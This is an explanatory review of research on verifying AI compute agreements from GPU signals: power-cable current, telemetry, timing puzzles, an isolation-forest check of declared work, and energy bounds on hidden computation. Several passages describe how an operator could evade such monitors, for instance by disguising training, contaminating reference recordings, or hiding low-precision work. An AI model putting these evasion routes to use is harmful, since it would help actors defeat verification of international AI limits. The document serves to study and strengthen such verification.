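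Training the classifier on several types of GPU largely solved this problem. The researchers trained it on eight types and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each type. Accuracy was 100 per cent on eight of the nine types and above 99 per cent on the B200.

A classifier trained on the other eight GPUs scored 100 per cent on the laptop GPU, while one trained on the laptop GPU itself scored only 95.1 per cent on unfamiliar programs. The eight GPUs supplied more training data and had probably run many of the same programs, which made the first classifier's test easier. The results therefore support using one classifier for many types of GPU, but they don't show how well it would classify a new program on a new GPU.

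There is no evidence on whether a classifier trained on the coil's signal from one H200 would work on another GPU, even another H200. Gargiulo and Kulp find the telemetry results encouraging, but a fast current signal includes ripple from the particular board's voltage regulators, which telemetry averages out. A classifier trained on one board may therefore be harder to use on another.

The type of training matters too. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) tested a one-class detector that had learned from recordings of a single GPU training Llama language models. Power readings from training Qwen, another family of language models, resembled those recordings. Readings from inference and from training ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled them less. The readings for BERT, which learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, fell close to the detector's decision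 boundary.

The detector had apparently learned to recognize only one kind of language-model training. This would suit a verifier who cares only about large language models of a familiar design. If developers adopted a new design or training method, the verifier would need recordings of that too. This approach is the reverse of a detector that learns only the work an operator has declared.

### Fast current or slow telemetry?

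The two main studies differ in so many ways that their accuracy figures don't show which instrument is better:

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Coil on the power cable | Telemetry from the GPU |
| Signals | One | Nine |
| Samples per second | About 10 million | 1 |
| Length of recording used | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| GPUs | One H200 | Nine types |
| Inference tested | Forward passes without text generation | Language, image and speech models |
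| Classes | Training, inference, non-AI | Training, anything else |
| Kept out of the training data | Whole models | Whole runs |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% |

The coil's high sampling rate should help it detect short events. It takes about 230,000 samples during a 23-millisecond dip, while telemetry that takes one reading a second will usually miss the dip. Telemetry is better for measuring things that barely affect the current, such as the amount of memory in use. A verifier could use both, and a mismatch between the coil's readings and the reported power would also be informative. Neither team recorded the same runs with both instruments, which would be the most direct way to compare them.

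Both teams also tested their classifiers on training that they had disguised as other work. Rahman and Tajdari's was right 95.2 per cent of the time on average against disguises missing from its training data. The average fell to 92.2 per cent when they included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier. Its accuracy on the whole collection was 98.2 per cent, which Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly quote as its average for unfamiliar disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier detected at least 99 per cent of training under three disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under a fourth. An additional rule raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. These four disguises reduced training throughput by 28 to 69 per cent.

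Telemetry also has to be accurate to be useful, quite apart from whether the operator has altered it. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power readings of an RTX 5080, a consumer GPU, against a smart plug that measured the whole computer. Across 13 ordinary workloads, including an idle GPU, they found

P_wall ≈ 0.97 · P_GPU + 76 W

so a rise of 100 watts in the GPU's reported power went with a rise of about 97 watts at the wall. Individual readings typically differed from this line by 38 watts. The agreement is also a little too good, because a computer's power supply wastes some energy, and the wall reading should rise faster than the GPU's. The check shows that the telemetry follows large changes in power, but it would not reveal an error of a few per cent.

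The plug's readings also included the power used by the rest of the computer, which GPU telemetry misses. In some of the disguised runs, the rest of the computer used 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The main processor used most of the extra power.

### Timing puzzles and performance counters

A verifier could give the GPU a puzzle and time the answer instead of observing the GPU passively. The answer should take longer if another program is using the circuits that the puzzle needs. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, for cases where the verifier can trust neither the GPU nor the computer it is in.

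In one type of puzzle, the GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target value. Each attempt has the same small chance of success, so the solution times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average. A single slow answer is therefore weak evidence. The standard error after n puzzles is 1/√n of the average, so a verifier needs about 100 puzzles to estimate the average time to within 10 per cent.

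Another puzzle is a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the previous result, and its solution time is much more predictable. The third uses large matrix multiplications, which compete with AI models for the GPU's tensor cores. On an NVIDIA T4 and an H100, a language model running on the same GPU delayed the answers, and larger models caused longer delays in the hash and matrix puzzles.

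Monfared and colleagues also tested a puzzle that checks how much memory is free. The GPU has to keep a 60 GB block of random data in its own memory and calculate a hash from it at unpredictable times. When the block was in the computer's main memory instead, the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights needed so much of the H100's memory that part of the block moved to main memory, which caused a clearly visible delay.

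None of these puzzles can distinguish training from inference, although Rahman and Tajdari describe the work as a study of detecting training. The competing programs in the experiments ran language models but did not train them. A slow answer shows only that something else is using the GPU. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure how often the tests would be wrong.

The memory test might still restrict training indirectly. On an 80 GB GPU, the block leaves 20 GB free. In the earlier example, training needs eight bytes per weight (for the weight, its gradient and two averages), while inference needs two. The free memory could hold a model of at most 2.5 billion weights during training or 10 billion during inference, and less in practice because both also store intermediate results. But legitimate work would lose three-quarters of the memory too. The other puzzles need less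 memory but run continuously, which increases the power draw and mostly slows legitimate inference.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model used for inference is as large or as small as its provider claims. It uses performance counters, which record events such as calculations and memory loads inside the GPU. If a provider claims that its model has at least 7 billion weights, the software searches for a smaller model that would explain the same counts. If it finds one, it does not verify the claim. A similar search tests a claimed maximum size.

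The code for this system, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests of whether it can check that a model is at least a claimed size. The tests use GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three types of GPU. They set the claimed minimum at 75 or 125 per cent of the model's true size, to see whether the system accepts true claims and rejects false ones. A verifier could use such a check to find out which model an operator is running, but the check does not detect training.

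Collecting the counters also slows the job down. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. That might be acceptable for an occasional spot check, but not for continuous monitoring.

### When training is rare

A verifier looking for rare training faces the same problem as an eavesdropper looking for one rare topic among thousands of conversations. If π is the share of windows that contain training, and r and f are again the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, now per window, then

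precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4 per cent of flags were correct, but 62 per cent of the runs were training. Suppose instead that a verifier monitors GPUs that are meant to run only inference, and that 1 per cent of windows contain training. Out of 10,000 windows:

| | Windows | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 99 |
| Other work | 9,900 | 303 |
| Total | 10,000 | 402 |

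Only about a quarter of the flags (99 of 402) would be correct. A GPU that never runs training would also produce about 88 false flags a day, because a day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows.

The verifier could raise the threshold for a flag, but would then miss more training. For 90 per cent of flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.06 to about 0.11 per cent.

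Waiting for several flags in a row might also help, because a training job usually lasts much longer than 30 seconds. If errors in different windows were independent, the classifier would wrongly flag three windows in a row about 0.003 per cent of the time. It would still flag all three windows of a training job 97 per cent of the time, and more than 99 per cent of triple flags would be correct.

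But the errors are probably correlated. An inference program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next, so watching for longer would only repeat the mistake. The false-alarm rate in a real data centre would then depend mostly on which programs its customers run. A verifier could investigate each program that causes false alarms once and add it to the classifier's training data, but they would need the operator's help and would have to keep doing this as new programs appeared.

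Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes a large test. If a classifier makes no false alarms in n independent recordings, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Gargiulo and Kulp had 420 recordings without training, so even with no false alarms on them, the true rate could be 0.7 per cent. At that rate, with training in 1 per cent of windows, more than two-fifths of flags would be wrong. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 independent recordings with no false alarms. The 420 recordings also came from only 42 different workloads, recorded ten times each, so they are worth fewer than 420 independent recordings.

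## Can a sensor check that a GPU runs only the work its operator declared?

A verifier could ask the operator what each GPU is supposed to be doing and check only that. It would then not need a classifier that can recognise training on unfamiliar chips and under unfamiliar disguises. Scher and Thiergart proposed a way to check declared work in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Kimpson calls it the signature check.

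The operator first gives inspectors temporary access to its code. The inspectors confirm that the chips are running a permitted job, such as answering users' prompts with a particular language model, and record the chips' power draw and network traffic as it runs. They do the same for the operator's other common jobs. After that, the verifier only compares sensor readings with these recordings. The inspectors look at the code again if the readings stop matching or the operator introduces a new kind of job.

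Scher and Thiergart see two weaknesses in the more obvious method, a classifier that the verifier trains on its own chips. The operator may use different chips, software or model designs, so its signals may not resemble the verifier's examples. A determined state could also disguise training as inference by running it less efficiently and accepting the delay. In their example, training uses 40 per cent of a chip's computing capacity on average and inference uses 20 per cent, so training at half speed would match inference on that measure. Under the signature check, disguised training would have to resemble one particular declared job rather than inference in general.

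However, inspectors may learn valuable secrets while they have access to the code. Scher and Thiergart suggest having inspectors live on site, with limited contact with their home country, until those secrets are out of date. The operator might not have to reveal its most sensitive data, because a model should produce much the same signals whether it answers questions about sport or about cybersecurity. Baker, Kulp and colleagues have suggested recording the signatures on the verifier's hardware instead, but then the signatures have to match those from the operator's chips.

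### Recognising jobs on supercomputers

The early evidence that jobs have recognisable power signatures came from supercomputers, whose owners want to detect misuse. In 2014, for example, researchers mined cryptocurrency on a machine belonging to the US National Science Foundation.

Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, used one sensor to measure the current of a whole rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The sensor recorded 120 values a second. They ran programs that imitate common scientific work, 50 times each, and trained a random forest to name the program from eight-second stretches of the recordings. Results varied widely among the ten programs they could test:

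| Program | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MINIFE, which drew the most current | 100% | 100% |
| BT, an equation solver | 94% | 97% |
| MG, another solver | 100% | 55% |
| EP, many independent calculations | 51% | 76% |
| IS, a sorting program | 17% | 100% |
| CG, a third solver | 50% | 3% |

The forest often confused EP with CG, because neither has a distinctive pattern. It also mislabelled stretches of most other programs as IS. The researchers summed recordings of several programs to imitate a busy rack. Accuracy fell, but they could still identify MINIFE among ten other programs with about 93 per cent precision.

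Copos and Peisert suggest that administrators could learn the signatures of common programs and investigate any job that matches none of them. This is very close to the signature check, but they did not test it. A random forest can't do it on its own, because it gives every recording one of the labels it has learned. Researchers have since used a sample of more than 60,000 jobs from 2021 to build a classifier for the Summit supercomputer that can label a job's power profile as new.

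A job can also be harder to recognize if it combines familiar activities in an unfamiliar order. In *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*, Granados, Probst and colleagues divided traces into phases and matched each phase to a known program, testing this on 388 traces from 21 benchmark programs. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues also propose using power draw to monitor jobs without interfering with them. But Kimpson points out that research on supercomputers has assumed that nobody is trying to hide work.

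### How an isolation forest scores a window

Kimpson found no earlier test of the signature check with external sensors, and ran one on a single H200. He made 62 recordings of the current in its power cable, totalling 23.4 hours. The declared work was prefill and decode with a small language model of 168 million weights, plus idle time. He also recorded non-AI work and training of the same model, both undisguised and disguised in five ways.

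He reduced each five-second window to 25 features adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's. He then used an isolation forest, a one-class detector like those that monitor embedded devices. The forest measures how easily random cuts separate a window from recordings of declared work.

To build each tree in the forest, a computer picks a random feature and a random cut-off between that feature's lowest and highest values in the recorded windows. It splits the windows at the cut-off, then repeats the process within each group. Suppose 255 windows have values between 1.0 and 1.1 for some feature, and one has a value of 2.0. The first cut on that feature has a 90 per cent chance of falling in the gap and isolating the odd window. Isolating a window from the middle of the cluster usually takes about ten cuts.

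A new window follows the same cuts, and its score is

score = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the number of cuts it takes to isolate the window, averaged over the 500 trees. The constant c is the average number of cuts for a typical sample of the size used to build each tree. The software normally uses 256 windows per tree, which makes c about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 cuts to isolate has a score of 0.5, and one that takes only five has a score of 0.71.

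All the cuts fall within the range of the original recordings, so a new window with a value of 300 would follow the same branches as one with a value of 3 and get the same score. A high score shows that a window is unusual, but not why.

Kimpson built the forest from recordings of decode, prefill and idle time. He set the threshold so that 95 per cent of the windows in separate recordings of decode and idle time, made on another day, scored below it. The two sets of recordings together are called the reference. For continuous monitoring, he started a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

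### Finding training inside declared inference

The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows in every disguised group, although the forest was fitted without any examples of training. Kimpson counted only windows with at least one complete training step. On a separate test day, the check wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of decode windows and 0.1 per cent of idle windows.

The recordings from the test day also contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Kimpson counted all of them as detected, including 47 that began while an alarm was already on. The median delay for the rest was 3.0 seconds. In all these episodes, the GPU alternated between training and inference. He did not test continuous monitoring on training that ran alongside inference as a second program, though the check flagged every window of such training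 in the earlier recordings.

The monitor raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. This is weak evidence of how often it would raise alarms on a GPU serving users, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The GPU spent the other 0.475 hours on decode. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but with so little data the true alarm rate during decode could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. The test day included no declared prefill.

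The scores for declared and undeclared work also overlapped slightly. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and undeclared ones between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold for flagging a window was 0.629, but Kimpson estimated that different calibration recordings could have raised it to 0.641. The lowest score for a window of hidden training was 0.658, so a modest change in the signal might have hidden it.

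A classifier that Kimpson trained on the same GPU did nearly as well. It detected all 188 episodes but raised three false alarms during the 0.475 hours of decode. This was an easy test for the classifier because it had learned from both the monitored GPU's declared work and examples of training.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. One, built partly from recordings of disguised training, labelled every window of declared prefill as training. The other mislabelled 2.4 per cent of prefill but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The comparison is rough because Kimpson could not fully reproduce the accuracy that Gargiulo and Kulp reported, but it shows that a verifier should test any classifier on the operator's permitted work before relying on it.

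### Loud and silent failures

The signature check depends on an accurate reference, because the monitor treats any declared job missing from it as undeclared. When Kimpson built the reference from decode recordings alone, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of idle time. He calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless in that state, but the constant alarms show the verifier that something is wrong.

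In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work. Kimpson produced one by fitting the forest without idle time but including idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. The forest scored idle windows high because they were unfamiliar, which raised the threshold to 0.786. Every window of hidden training scored below that, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on the test day's declared work, so its alarm record looked slightly better than the working monitor's.

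An operator could cause the same kind of failure deliberately by running training while the inspectors record the reference. The training could raise the threshold or make the forest classify training as normal. Kimpson found that either kind of contamination could hide later training without causing false alarms. A verifier therefore can't conclude from a lack of alarms that the monitor is working.

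He compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, a recording of a warhead that inspectors believe is genuine. The check is useful only if they can show that the recorded warhead was genuine.

### Protecting the reference

The main safeguard is for inspectors to witness the recordings and make sure the operator cannot train a model during them. This could be difficult, because the operator controls the software on the GPU. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are reading is the code that is running.

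The verifier should also record the reference over several sessions. Kimpson made references from about four minutes of decode on a single day. On average, they flagged 29 per cent of decode windows from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the remaining windows from the same run. These references were much smaller than the main one and used a different flagging rule, so the 29 per cent figure doesn't predict how a longer one-day recording would perform.

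With the full reference, decode looked stable over five days, though three of the five runs were part of that reference. The check flagged five of 850 windows, each the first in its run. Idle time was less consistent. The check flagged 9 per cent of idle windows on the calibration day but 0.1 per cent on the day before. Aliased noise may have dominated the idle recordings, so a filter might change this result.

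Once the monitor is running, the verifier can test it with known training. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's undisguised training runs, while the monitor that had silently failed flagged only 0.17 per cent of the windows in those runs. A single test run would have exposed the failure. The tests also need to include disguised training, because a partly contaminated monitor may flag undisguised training, which is relatively easy to detect, but miss training that looks more like declared work. The verifier should also test the monitor on declared work that was not part of the reference, to find gaps in the reference before they cause constant alarms.

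### What an alarm means

An alarm means that the GPU did something that does not match the declaration, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a run that did the calculations of training but discarded each weight update, so the model never changed. Plain training, hidden training and non-AI work all scored in the same narrow range, and a higher score was not evidence that training was more likely.

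Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An anomaly triggers an investigation but doesn't alone establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake, or had a good reason to change its work at short notice. Someone has to investigate each alarm, so the cost of the system depends partly on how often alarms occur. If every GPU raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day.

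The declaration also helps with Sommer and Paxson's objection that normal behaviour is too varied to record. An agreement can require operators to declare every job, so that any undeclared job counts as an anomaly, whether or not it is harmful. This rule is clear, but operators must keep their declarations complete, and inspectors may have to make new recordings whenever the software changes.

### From one small model to a real service

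Kimpson tested three kinds of declared work with one model on one GPU, but did not test how the reference would have to grow as an operator declared more work. A commercial operator may run many models, with prompts of different lengths and a load that changes throughout the day. Each addition to the reference could make the forest accept a wider range of signals, including some that resemble training. Scher and Thiergart hope that a few popular models will account for most of the work, and that small variations of a job will have similar signatures.

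The model was also thousands of times smaller than the largest open models. Large models run on many GPUs that exchange data, but Kimpson measured only one GPU and recorded no network traffic. His probe also missed the current the GPU drew through its PCIe slot.

None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and the experiment left out the disguise that had reduced detection most in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Except for the 188 episodes, the results on disguised training came from recordings Kimpson had while developing the method. Scher and Thiergart want a check that works against a state with skilled engineers and a large budget. A stronger test would give a team with those resources the declared signatures and let it try to hide training on a working inference service.

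## Can a power meter show how much computation was done?

An agreement on AI might limit the computation used to train a model. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of US Executive Order 14110, which temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A power meter could help check such a limit because every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies, and the operator controls most of the causes of that variation.

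### Estimates when the operator cooperates

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate the computation used in training. One counts the operations that the model's design and training data require, with a multiplication and an addition counting as two. The other starts from the hardware, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues write it as

operations = training time × number of GPUs × peak operations per second × utilisation

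Utilisation here means the share of the peak rate that the job achieves, so a GPU can be busy all the time and still have a utilisation of 40 per cent. An A100 has a published peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 1,000 of them train a model for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

An inspector can count GPUs and hours, but may have only the operator's word for the utilisation. Power offers a check, since a GPU usually draws more power when it does more work. In its simplest form, the estimate is

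operations = (E − P_extra · t) / e

where E is the energy used above the idle level, t is the length of the job, P_extra is a fixed amount of extra power that any job needs, and e is the energy per operation. The verifier finds P_extra and e by running jobs with known numbers of operations.

*flop around and find out llm training workload size* first tested this kind of estimate on a Jetson Orin Nano, with an error below 10 per cent. It then used two V100s, older data-centre GPUs, to run 88 small language-model training jobs. It repeatedly calibrated the estimate on two-thirds of the jobs and tested it on the rest.

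Estimates from power alone had a median error of 12.9 per cent. Adding memory activity and the traffic between the GPUs increased the error to 15.1 per cent, but a small neural network that used all three signals reduced it to 10.4 per cent. If power is nearly enough, a verifier might not need to install probes on the links between GPUs, which is harder than installing power meters.

These jobs were much more alike than a verifier could expect. All used 16-bit numbers and kept both GPUs busy at least 80 per cent of the time. The power readings came from the GPUs' own telemetry. When the author designed training jobs to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and the worst estimate was 41 per cent too low.

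### How much energy an operation takes

To study an operator who may understate the work, Kimpson and colleagues rearrange the standard power equation so that it counts operations instead of clock ticks:

P = rF + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each one takes. P₀ is the overhead, the power not used for computing, such as leakage and cooling. r depends on the voltage but not on the clock frequency, because a faster clock increases F and the switching power in the same proportion.

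Engineers usually give r in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A GPU that performs a trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each uses 1 watt on them.

The number format has the largest effect on the energy used per operation. On chips made with 7-nanometre technology, like the A100, a multiplication takes 1.31 picojoules with 32-bit floating-point numbers, 0.21 with bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format) and 0.07 with 8-bit integers (Lemieux and Overton, 2026, *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*). Shorter numbers use so much less energy because the number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of digits it handles.

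A GPU uses far more energy than its multipliers alone, because it also has to move data and control the calculation. Kimpson and colleagues measured the A100's energy use per operation, which ranged from 0.79 pJ for 8-bit matrices full of zeros to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit matrices designed to switch as many bits as possible.

A GPU's power draw depends on the values in the matrices it multiplies, even when the number format is fixed. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues multiplied large matrices of 64-bit numbers on an A100. The GPU drew 239 watts when all the entries in each matrix were the same and 398 watts when they were random. The random version also ran about 4 per cent slower, so it used about 74 per cent more energy per operation. The arrangement of the values also affected power draw. The GPU drew as much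 power for matrices that were half zeros as for fully random ones if the zeros were spread evenly.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues that found power changes of up to nearly 40 per cent. They worked mainly on an A100 and repeated some experiments on three other types of GPU. In the main experiments, running time stayed the same to within microseconds, so timing the job would not have revealed the change in power.

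In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, fetching the matrices from the memory chips instead of the cache changed the energy per operation by only about 4 per cent, because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times. They expect a much larger effect for work that is limited by memory.

For example, the energy per operation in language model decode depends on how many users the GPU serves at once. Lemieux and Overton put the energy of reading 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory at 350 pJ, so reading a 16-bit weight takes about 88 pJ. If the GPU serves one user, it performs two operations with that weight, and memory alone adds 44 pJ per operation. If it processes tokens for 64 users together, memory adds about 0.7 pJ per operation. This rough calculation suggests that energy per operation could vary much more in declared inference than in the matrix multiplications in these tests.

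Published figures for energy per operation also cover different parts of the hardware. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) lists the A100 at 780 billion operations per second per watt, which works out at 1.28 pJ per operation for the whole card. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes 0.52 pJ for the tensor cores alone in the newer H100 and counts memory energy separately. A verifier who divided a GPU's total energy by a figure for the tensor cores alone would overestimate the number of operations.

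### How much hidden work fits the same reading

Suppose a meter shows that a GPU is using 100 watts for computing. The GPU could be doing 46 trillion operations a second at 2.19 pJ each, 91 trillion at 1.10 pJ, or 196 trillion at 0.51 pJ, and the reading cannot show which.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate the maximum amount of undeclared work that such a reading could conceal. They assume that the verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in the number format the operator stated. Without that confirmation, an operator could skip the declared work and use that energy for something else.

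Over a period of length T, the GPU uses energy

E = r_dec · C_dec + r_hid · C_hid + E₀

C_dec and C_hid are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_dec and r_hid are the average energy used per operation of each kind, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier knows E and C_dec, but knows only that r_dec lies between r_lo and r_hi and that E₀ lies within a range of width ΔE₀.

Hidden work adds energy, so only a high total is suspicious. The verifier can object only if E is higher than honest work could explain, which means higher than r_hi · C_dec plus the largest possible overhead. The most hidden work fits below that limit if the declared work and the overhead are both as cheap as possible. If r_min is the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation, then

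C_hid ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) · C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_min

The numerator is the energy that the verifier cannot account for, and dividing it by r_min converts it into operations.

It helps to express everything as a share of C_max, the number of operations the GPU could perform in the period at its peak rate F_max in the declared format. Let h be the declared work as a share of C_max, and β the largest amount of hidden work on the same scale. The energy limit is then s·h + b, with

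s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_min

b = ΔP₀ / (r_min · F_max)

where ΔP₀ is the width of the overhead range in watts. The slope s measures how much more work could be hidden for each additional unit of declared work, and b is the amount that the uncertain overhead could hide even with no declared work.

Hidden work also needs time on the GPU. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. In that time the GPU may run hidden work in a faster number format than the declared work. If γ is the ratio of the two peak rates, the capacity limit is (1 − h)γ. Both limits apply, so

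β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)γ]

The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work means more energy that the verifier can't pin down. The capacity limit falls, because less of the machine is free. As long as b is smaller than γ, β is highest where they meet:

h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

If the energy needed for declared work becomes very uncertain, s grows and β* approaches γ, where energy measurements provide almost no information and only the machine's capacity limits how much undeclared work it could run.

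### The figures for an A100

The declared work in the main example uses 16-bit numbers, for which Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. The overhead range is 41.2 watts wide, which covers the difference between a cold GPU and one that has just finished heavy work, plus an allowance for meter error.

To find the least energy a hidden operation could use, they added increasing amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed job in ten-second periods and measured how much the total energy rose. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have overstated the energy each one added, because the GPU draws its idle power with or without the extra work. The rise was 0.53 pJ per operation, and they used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty.

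The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so γ = 2. The other quantities follow:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

| Declared work (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Largest amount of hidden work (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
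| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.70 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the worst case, declared work uses 42 per cent of the GPU's capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. The verifier can't account for up to 1.09 pJ per operation, which comes to 143 watts. Together with the 41 watts of uncertain overhead, that could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.51 pJ each. The verifier therefore can't use the meter to rule out more hidden work than the whole GPU could do in the declared format. That much hidden work is possible because it runs in a format that is twice as fast.

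This bound rests on assumptions that favor the operator. It assumes that declared and hidden work both use the least energy per operation and that overhead is at its lowest, a combination that may be impossible on a real GPU. The lowest-energy hidden operations also multiplied zeros, so they computed nothing useful. The capacity limit uses published peak rates. With the rates that Kimpson and colleagues achieved, 247 trillion operations a second in 16-bit and 308 trillion in 8-bit, β* would be 0.91.

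In another respect, the bound may be too low, because the researchers could not control the clock, which stayed within about 3 per cent of one speed throughout the main measurements. An operator who could choose the clock speed could vary the energy used for declared work over a wider range, and perhaps do hidden work with less energy too.

A test on a real A100 showed that an operator could hide at least 41% of the GPU's capacity. Readings from a power meter that covers only one GPU, combined with a check of the declared number format, are therefore weak evidence of how much computation was done.

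### What more the verifier would need to know

Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how far the bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | What it changes | β* |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the declared number format | Starting point | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed | Uncertainty in the declared cost falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
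| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model work they measured | Cheapest hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The GPU was in use throughout | Overhead range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own GPU shows how much energy the work should use with its actual data. The remaining uncertainty of 0.05 pJ, which is partly a guess, allows for differences between the verifier's GPU and the operator's. Energy use on three more A100s agreed within 2 to 3 per cent, but the researchers did not compare different GPU models, driver versions or cooling systems. They suggest the uncertainty might be 0.2 pJ for chips from different manufacturers, which would raise β* from 0.34 to about 0.54.

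The larger problem is that the verifier measures the energy per operation at its own clock speed, while the operator may have used a slower clock and a lower voltage. Suppose the declared work takes 2.19 pJ per operation on the verifier's GPU. If voltage can change the energy by a factor of about 1.5, as estimated, the operator may have used only 1.46 pJ. That leaves 0.73 pJ per operation unexplained, so s is about 1.4 and β* is about 1, and re-running the work would have achieved very little.

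The verifier could learn the clock speed in three ways, but Kimpson and colleagues consider none of them ready for use. The GPU could report its speed in a form that the operator can't falsify, the facility could fix all its clocks at one speed, or an antenna could pick up the clock's emissions. Once the verifier knew the speed, it could look up the voltage in the chip's table of speeds and voltages.

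The next step, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on an assumption about the hidden work that no sensor can check. To measure how much energy useful work takes, the researchers ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, in mostly 8-bit form on real text. In the two versions they tested, each operation added 2.54 or 3.21 pJ, about five to six times as much as multiplying zeros. They do not claim that all useful computation takes this much energy, and an operator who found useful work that took less could hide more of it than the 0.071 figure implies.

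A weaker assumption is that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, because training a leading model with 8-bit integers does not seem viable. Hidden work then has no speed advantage, and its minimum energy use rises to 0.76 pJ. This gives a β* of 0.66, or 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed. The assumption may not hold on newer chips. Lemieux and Overton note that training with 8-bit formats began to succeed in 2019, and NVIDIA has since added 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point circuits, which the A100 lacks.

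The last step is the easiest to justify. The verifier can ignore the lowest idle reading because a GPU that runs declared and hidden work throughout the period cannot be cold. About 70 per cent of the remaining β* of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. A trusted direct measurement of the overhead would reduce β* to about 0.03.

### From one GPU to a facility

All of these figures come from one GPU model with one driver on one cluster. The equations apply to any chip, but s, b and γ would differ on another.

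The energy readings came from a counter inside the GPU. Its accuracy is uncertain, and it may have the same gaps that Yang and colleagues found in the A100's power readings. A real verifier would use an external meter, but its readings would include cooling and power conversion losses, which would make the overhead more uncertain and increase b.

The bound also uses only the total energy. If the energy per operation can change freely from moment to moment, the pattern of power over time adds nothing to an estimate of the total work. Real GPUs have limits on how fast their power and clock speed can change, so a verifier who modelled those limits might get a tighter bound.

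Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole facility. A facility's GPUs share power supplies and cooling, and the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among them and which number formats to use. How these choices would affect the bound is an open question.

If the bound grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, a β* of 1.16 on 10,000 A100s would allow about 1.1 × 10²⁶ hidden operations in a year, slightly more than the threshold in the executive order. A β* of 0.059 would allow about 6 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold, but at a facility with 200,000 A100s, hidden operations could still exceed the threshold within a year.

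## Can training be seen in the power of a whole data centre?

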